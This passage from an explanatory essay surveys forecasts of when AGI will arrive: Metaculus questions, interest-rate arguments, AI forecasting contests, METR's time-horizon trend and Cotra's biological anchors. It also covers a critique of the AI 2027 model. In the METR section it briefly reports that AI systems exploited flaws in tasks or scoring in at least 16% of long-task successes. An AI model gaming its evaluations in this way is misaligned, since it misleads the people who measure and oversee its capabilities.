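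Unlike LEAP's definition, these criteria don't require the system to be on sale. Nor do they require it to do every task more cheaply than a person, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does. 80,000 Hours considers them both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a company might replace all its human researchers with a system that still couldn't build the model car. A system could also pass every test without being able to work independently on a long project or have original scientific ideas, so it might be unable to do most remote jobs.

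In 2020, Metaculus's median date for this system was roughly 2070. By early 2025 it was about 2031, and by February 2026 it had moved back to 2033. The latest forecast, from around the middle of 2026, was November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. A shift of about forty years over six years of forecasting suggests either that the new evidence was extremely surprising or that the original forecast was based on little evidence.

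Forecasts that move earlier can also overshoot. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which must, for example, solve the maths section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median date was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. In mid-2026 the question was still open, with a median of September 2027. One missed median is weak evidence of overshooting, since half of all medians should turn out too early. The question may also have stayed open partly because few people have a reason to test a modern AI on an old video game.

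Metaculus's forecast of 2030 is 17 years earlier than the date from LEAP's superforecasters. The two forecasts use different definitions and come from different groups of people. Metaculus doesn't choose its forecasters, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who answer the site's AI questions are unusually interested in AI.

### What bond prices might reveal

Betting markets give people a financial reason to be right, but few gamblers want to wait decades to be paid. People who buy long-term government bonds do lend money for 30 years or more, so bond prices might contain a forecast of when AI will transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that they do, and that investors did not expect such a transformation within 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices already reflect the available information.)

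Their argument rests on how people divide spending between the present and the future. Someone who expects to be much richer later has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people feel this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers plentiful, so interest rates rise. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey relation,

$$r=\rho+\theta g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), $\rho$ is how much people discount the future simply because it is later, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $\theta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With $\rho=1\%$ and $\theta=1$, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

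The same argument works if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would not live to use their savings. A yearly chance $h$ of extinction adds about $h$ to the interest rate. Either way, people who expect transformative AI soon should want to spend more and lend less. But in 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

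The size of the effect depends heavily on how confident investors are. A bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years will be worth almost nothing to its owner if explosive growth or extinction comes well before then, but will keep its usual value otherwise. If investors give those two outcomes a combined probability $p$, the bond's price can fall by at most a fraction $p$, which raises its yearly interest rate by at most $-\ln(1-p)/30$. That is 0.7 percentage points for $p=20\%$ and 2.3 for $p=50\%$. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but many other influences on rates could hide the effect of a 20% chance.

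AGI might also arrive without explosive growth. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, although only 35 people have answered. That would be very high by historical standards. With the same $\rho$ and $\theta$, it implies a real interest rate of about 8%, even if all the growth reached consumers. An investor who expects AGI in 2030 could therefore still expect much lower interest rates than someone who predicts growth of 30%.

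Critics have also attacked the Ramsey relation's account of how people behave. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it produces new things they badly want, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, the dollar may matter more. People would then save more in advance, and interest rates could fall.

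Fear of extinction would not necessarily lead people to borrow and spend. Someone with large debts would be in trouble if the world survived, so it may be wiser to plan for survival. Fears of long stagnation, which push interest rates down, may also offset the effect of expected AI-driven growth, so rates could be low despite a substantial chance of transformative AI.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used data from many countries to show that long-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth. This supports the link between growth and interest rates, though ordinary differences in growth between countries are far smaller than 30% a year.

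In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, that would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth or become less worried about extreme outcomes. Under Marginal Revolution's argument, it could also mean that the prospect of better AI makes people save more. As long as both readings are possible, forecasters can't derive a date for AGI from interest rates.

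### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus runs a regular contest between its paid forecasters and AI bots. In the latest round, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

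The gap of 0.26 points is too small to distinguish from luck. If the two teams were equally good, they would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because the results vary so much from question to question that a real difference could go unnoticed. The near-tie also applies only to the best AI forecasters, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

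Other contests show similar results. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. However, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that such tournament wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

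ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some of its questions, which is a weakness because an AI could do well on those questions by copying the price. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying the market would be useful for many purposes, but it wouldn't help forecast a goal for which no good market exists.

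Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires several abilities that these contests hardly test. One is answering conditional questions, since most published timelines assume, for instance, no major slowdown. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Newer systems may have improved, and the Institute is preparing a better test.

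AI forecasters also seem to share the superforecasters' habit of underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't correct this. Experts at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

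The largest gap in the evidence concerns long-range forecasts. The questions in Wilson's summer contest resolved between May and August 2026, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about forecasts for 2050. AI makes a new kind of test possible because developers can restrict the information a system has. Forecasting companies already test their systems by giving them snapshots of old data and checking their predictions of events that have since happened. In principle, researchers could train an AI only on text from before 1990 and ask it about the following decades. They would need enough old text to train a capable system and would have to keep out every trace of later events.

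## Extending measured trends

A forecaster can measure progress and project it forward instead of asking people for a date. The forecaster chooses a quantity that tracks progress, fits a curve to its growth, and names the level that counts as reaching the goal. The forecast is the date when the curve crosses that level.

Computer chess suited the method unusually well. Programs improved steadily for two decades, and because people and programs play the same game, everyone knew how strong a program had to be to beat the world champion. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend and predicted a year very close to the correct one, 1997. Muehlhauser discussed this example in a 2013 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wanted a similar measure for AI in general, but knew of none. Such a measure would have to grow predictably, and some level of it would have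 to imply human-level AI. Researchers have since built measures that grow predictably, but identifying that level is still usually the weakest step.

### Computing power

The early forecasts used computing power because Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had held for decades. Forecasters based the level needed for human-level AI on estimates of how much computing the human brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), put this at about 10 trillion operations per second and expected personal computers to reach it by 2030. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used a figure of 10,000 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, which alone moves the forecast date by about 20 years.

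The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge also relied on hardware trends in 1993, when he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ten years later he conceded that sufficient hardware might arrive before anyone had solved the software problem. The economist Robin Hanson also points out that AI requires software as well as hardware.

Better software also reduces the hardware a task needs. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. According to MIRI, Deep Junior played at the same level in 2003 with a hundredth of that. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms for the other factor of 43,000. Human-level AI may therefore arrive before computers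 match the brain's processing power, if the right program needs much less hardware than the brain seems to, or decades afterward, if the program takes that long to develop.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

Even a projection of the right quantity becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond estimated how much accuracy declines in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They collected the cost histories of 53 technologies, projected each one forward from many points in its past, and compared the projections with the actual costs that followed.

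In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have standard deviation $K$ and the forecaster has estimated the trend from $m$ years of changes, the error in the logarithm of cost after $\tau$ years has variance

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that never cancels because the forecaster repeats it every year. The misjudged trend contributes more error than the shocks once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

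If $K=0.2$ and the forecaster has ten years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.2 after one year, 2.4 after ten and 4.7 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other, which makes the errors larger. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

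A measurement error shifts a forecast date less when the trend is faster. If costs fall by 10% a year, an error of a factor of 2.4 shifts the date by more than eight years. If a quantity doubles every four months, even an error of a factor of ten shifts it by only 13 months. This holds only if the trend continues. Farmer and Lafond's formula can't be used to predict whether it will, because it assumes that the underlying rate stays the same.

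### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are poorly suited to measuring long-term trends because AI soon gets nearly everything right on them. Leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Their replacements are harder and use different scales. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has written a test hard enough for it.

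METR deals with this by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a human expert needs. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick the shell script out of four file names. An eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

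METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks. For 21 tasks without human times, it used its researchers' estimates. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length:

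$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time people needed for the task, $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With $\beta=0.86$, a typical steepness, a system with that horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and 22% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

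The last stage was to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. From GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The 95% confidence interval was 166 to 240 days.

An AI's "time horizon" refers to how long tasks take people, though many people think it means how long the AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

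Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate. Ord estimated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI would take about 14 months to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that the curve has only two parameters, so a system that starts solving a few very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it has become no worse at short tasks.

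### The latest figures and the end of the ruler

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50% horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

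The intervals are wide because the tasks had become too easy. To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successes on long tasks illegitimate, because the AI had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring.

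These problems affect the height of the trend line more than its slope. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI, every system's measured horizon will be too high, but the doubling time will change less. However, tasks that are unusually easy only at the long end would inflate the newest systems' horizons most, making progress look faster than it was.

In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

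### Which stretch of data to fit

METR's doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it published these figures:

| Systems released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged set's figure since 2019 uses old measurements for the earliest systems. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the enlarged set, GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher and one version of GPT-4's was 57% lower, which made the recent trend steeper even though the AI systems hadn't changed.

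The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a partial check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per system. Its statistical model gives each system a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$, and predicts a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

The index uses systems that have taken some of the same tests to link easy benchmarks to hard ones, so it can keep rising after any single benchmark saturates. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

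Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. These rates are close to METR's long-run and recent trends. The agreement makes it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of METR's tasks, although both sets of results come from the same systems, which were built to do well on similar kinds of test.

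A forecaster still has to decide which trend will continue. The long trend is based on more data and covers several changes in how companies build AI. The recent trend reflects current methods, but Kwa and colleagues had data on only seven leading systems from 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in it. Much of the speed-up may have come from reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies increased their spending on this very quickly from a low base. They can't keep increasing it that quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing power, and the trend might then slow again.

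Recent growth rates can also change with a few new releases. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the best system had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was the real one. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March the forecast already looked too low.

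Todd, who had often split the difference between the two trends, reports that AI stayed on the faster one through October 2026. This supports using the recent data for forecasts a year or two ahead. The case is weaker for forecasts of five years or more, because nobody has observed the faster trend for three years. Progress could also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI now speeds up AI research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is hard to see unless the chart includes systems that companies haven't released.

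### From task length to a date

To turn the trend into a date, the forecaster has to choose the time horizon that would count as reaching the goal. Kwa and colleagues chose a work-month of 167 hours. They cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI could write large applications and make scientific discoveries if it could outperform most experts who had a month to do the same task. They added that new employees start to become useful after about a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trend lines to a workday, a workweek, a work-month and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

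Suppose that the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. This is close to the best measurements from that spring, which were between 3 and 4 hours. The number of doublings to a work-month is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{3.1}\approx5.75,$$

and a work-year takes about 9.3.

| Target at 80% success | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 23 months, April 2028 | 40 months, September 2029 |
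| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 37 months, June 2029 | 65 months, October 2031 |

Starting from 4 hours instead of 3.1 brings the forecast dates forward by less than three months. The choice of doubling time matters much more, moving them by 17 to 28 months, as does the choice between a month and a year as the target, which moves them by 14 to 25 months.

The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a system that fails half the time isn't reliable, and that METR's chart has no data for 95% or 99% success. METR replies that it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that it expects this horizon to grow at a similar rate. Even if it does, the forecast date would be later. Ord explains METR's data with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take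 a human. In that model the 99% horizon is about 22 times shorter than the 80% horizon, so it would reach a work-month about 4.5 doublings, or 18 to 31 months, later.

A forecaster can therefore get any date in the table, and several outside it, from the same measurements. METR's data don't show that 167 hours is the right level or that 80% is the right success rate. No horizon on software tasks would be enough for HLMI, which covers every kind of task. A company that wants to hand over a month of programming at a time could sensibly use 167 hours, though it would still have to check the work.

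Published error bars usually leave out the possibility that the trend will change. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a 50% horizon of one work-month was mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling their tasks, runs and systems, but they say most of their real uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

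### Exponential growth and ceilings

Many technologies grow exponentially at first but later level off at a ceiling, following a logistic curve. Early on, a logistic curve is almost impossible to tell apart from an exponential. When a logistic curve with ceiling $L$ has reached $H$, it has fallen below the exponential it started from by a fraction $H/L$. If the ceiling is ten times the present level, the shortfall so far is only 10%. METR could not detect a shortfall that small, since its interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. But with the present horizon at 12 hours, that ceiling would be 120 hours, and the horizon would never reach a work-month.

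METR defends the exponential fit by arguing that growth shows no sign of slowing. It tried straight-line and hyperbolic fits on the data up to March 2025, and both did much worse. A logistic fit wouldn't help a forecaster much, because tiny changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to put a particular ceiling in the forecast, but a weaker reason to believe that there isn't one within the next six or nine doublings.

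The curve could also bend upwards. A person who can manage a two-month project can often manage a four-month one, and Kwa and colleagues note that a truly general AI could have an infinite horizon. The statistical reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. If going from 100 hours to 200 requires less improvement than going from one hour to two, steady progress in AI would make the horizon grow faster than exponentially. If it requires more, the horizon's growth would slow down.

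Percentage scores have a similar but milder problem. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at the start, fast ones in the middle and slow ones again near the top. Todd attributes some past underestimates to overlooking this curve, since a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The ECI's formula accounts for the curve. When a benchmark is nearly saturated, though, a few faulty questions can affect scores more than real differences between systems do, and no formula can recover those differences from the scores.

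### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, a program can mark the answer, no other people are involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes the results nearly worthless for predicting what AI will do in the economy, and also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group.

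Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though the horizons were very different. If messiness only shortens the horizon without slowing its growth, the forecaster can correct for it by adding a few doublings.

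The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI's results were in line with the contractors' times. A ten-hour METR task may therefore correspond to an hour or two of work for an experienced employee. At the recent rate of doubling, that difference corresponds to 9 to 17 months of progress.

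Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and these show a larger gap. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam puts the horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-style horizon inferred from the ECI is 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict, and a fixed correction can't account for that slower growth.

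OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result from similar data. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, close to METR's trend.

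On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely moved, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Both calculations are rough, because they assume that every task sits in the middle of its range and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But they suggest why Naam and OpenAI can describe similar data so differently. The agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Someone who needs only half the attempts to succeed can expect METR's growth rate to carry over to real work, but there is currently little evidence that it does at 80%.

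The results also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. An average doesn't show this difference, and a job that needs both abilities will depend on the weaker one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI systems on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two systems with the highest scores on the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

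Judgment is even harder to extrapolate. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, Newsroom America reports, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Future systems may well do better, but forecasters can't calculate a growth rate from a score of zero.

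## Models that turn compute and research effort into dates

A trend line shows how fast AI has been improving, but not why. If AI improves because companies buy more chips and hire more researchers, progress should slow when money runs short and speed up when AI takes over some of the research. To include such effects, forecasters estimate how much computing power or research the goal requires, project how fast the supply will grow, and find the first year in which supply meets the requirement. Because these numbers are uncertain, a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different values from the forecasters' ranges. The resulting years form a probability distribution for when the goal will be reached.

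Most of these models measure the supply in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithm quality. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute between two AI systems as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer system using the older algorithms. If the newer system used twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, the gain is fourfold.

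### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in 2020. It estimates when a company could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra first estimated how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra based the estimates on comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

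Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that about $10^{15}$ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. The simplest anchor is the $10^{24}$ operations a brain would do at that rate in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. It looks too low, because that much computation cost only about $10 million in 2020. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution had done about $10^{41}$ operations.

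Most of the weight went to anchors between these extremes. They assume an artificial neural network that does roughly as much computing per second as a brain, or somewhat more, and estimate how much training it would need from experience with smaller networks. The estimate depends heavily on the horizon, the length of time the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A system that predicts the next word in a text gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company may wait months.

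| Anchor | Assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
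| Evolution | Training repeats the computing done by evolving animals | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of the anchors was right. Each successive horizon band multiplies the requirement by about a thousand.

Cotra then projected what companies could afford. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations in 2020, and Cotra expected that number to double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it came to about 1% of US economic output. A company can train the system once

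$$M(t)\,P(t)\,A(t)\ge R,$$

where $M$ is the money spent, $P$ the number of operations per dollar, $A$ the improvement in algorithms since 2020, and $R$ the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms.

Suppose that $R$ is $10^{34}$, which is well inside Cotra's range, and that algorithms become twice as efficient every two and a half years. In 2025 a billion dollars buys $4\times10^{26}$ operations, and algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run is equivalent to $1.6\times10^{27}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. That figure has to double about 22.6 times to reach $10^{34}$. Rising spending, cheaper computing and better algorithms together add 1.3 doublings a year, so it reaches $R$ in 2042. If $R is a thousand times higher, the date moves only to about 2054, even though by then spending has hit its ceiling and grows no faster than the economy.

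Cotra's best guesses gave a median of about 2050. The most aggressive values Cotra found plausible gave about 2040, and the most conservative gave about 2080.

### Can a brain tell us what AI will cost?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that such comparisons can't give a date. The arrival of human-level AI, he said, depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and a large error in either makes the predicted date useless, however good the graph is.

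Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who expected supercomputers to reach the brain's estimated processing power by 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow, because nobody knew how to write the program.

Brains and computers also use their operations differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so brains depend on doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can imitate this by doing the same things very quickly one after another, but neurons can't imitate a long chain of fast steps. Yudkowsky concluded that someone who understood intelligence well could build a human-level mind that used fewer operations than the brain. The first working design would probably rely on ideas that nobody had in 2020, so the amount of computation needed with 2020 methods is irrelevant.

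Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was most useful as a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI would take. He argued that if companies could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, transformative AI would probably not take much longer, and a clever discovery would only make it arrive sooner. Moravec had considered only the cost of running a system, but Cotra also estimated the cost of training one.

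This defence answers the comparison with Moravec quite well, but most people who cited the model treated 2050 as a best guess, not an upper limit. A different defence is that more computing power also brings more knowledge, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. This is clearly partly right, but newer algorithms often work better on old computers too, which suggests that earlier researchers lacked ideas as well as hardware.

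### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's hardware forecast was also close. Its projected prices and spending imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about $4\times10^{26}$ operations, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run that year used about $5\times10^{26}$.

The forecast for algorithmic progress was much too slow. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Using eight months in the example above, with everything else unchanged, moves the crossing from 2042 to 2032. The biggest mistake was therefore about the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters knew least about.

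In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly because language models made training with short horizons look more promising. They had learned to do fairly long tasks although most of their training consisted of predicting the next word. Cotra had also started to set a less demanding threshold, AI that could automate AI research, since such AI could develop whatever was still missing.

### A curve that fixes the date

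The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would take over the coding in AI research. One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave roughly equal probability to the horizon doubling every 4.5 months and to it doubling first in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

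titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the model's code in June 2025 and found that the accelerating curve largely determines the answer by itself. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}=45\,(1-0.9^n)\text{ months}.$$

This can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by about the start of 2029. Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon required for the goal can change that. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, thought that a horizon of 1.5 months of work would be enough, while Eli Lifland required ten years. Their requirements differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve they lead to similar dates:

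| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The full model then shortened these waits to allow for AI speeding up research. A Reddit user ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

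An infinite horizon isn't absurd in itself, and the forecasters used the curve only until it reached their threshold. titotal's better objection was that they had little evidence for this particular curve. They hadn't fitted it to METR's full record, they had chosen the 10% by judgment without allowing for uncertainty, and many other accelerating curves would have fit the data equally well. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as long as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and the internet has far fewer tutorials for year-long projects than for short ones.

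One argument given for the model, that companies now release AI models sooner after training than they used to, supported the opposite conclusion. Shorter delays bunch the release dates together, so progress measured by release date looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument after reading a draft of the critique. In a version of the model from that June, the 10% could also vary, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

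Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential AI forecasting models the way others test climate models, by varying the assumptions and comparing the predictions with what happens. In this case, one person tested the AI Futures Project's model in their spare time. This was possible because the project had published its code, and it probably wouldn't have been possible with a forecast from an expert who simply named a year.

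### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its entire earlier model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's dates for the full automation of coding were about three years later, mainly because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

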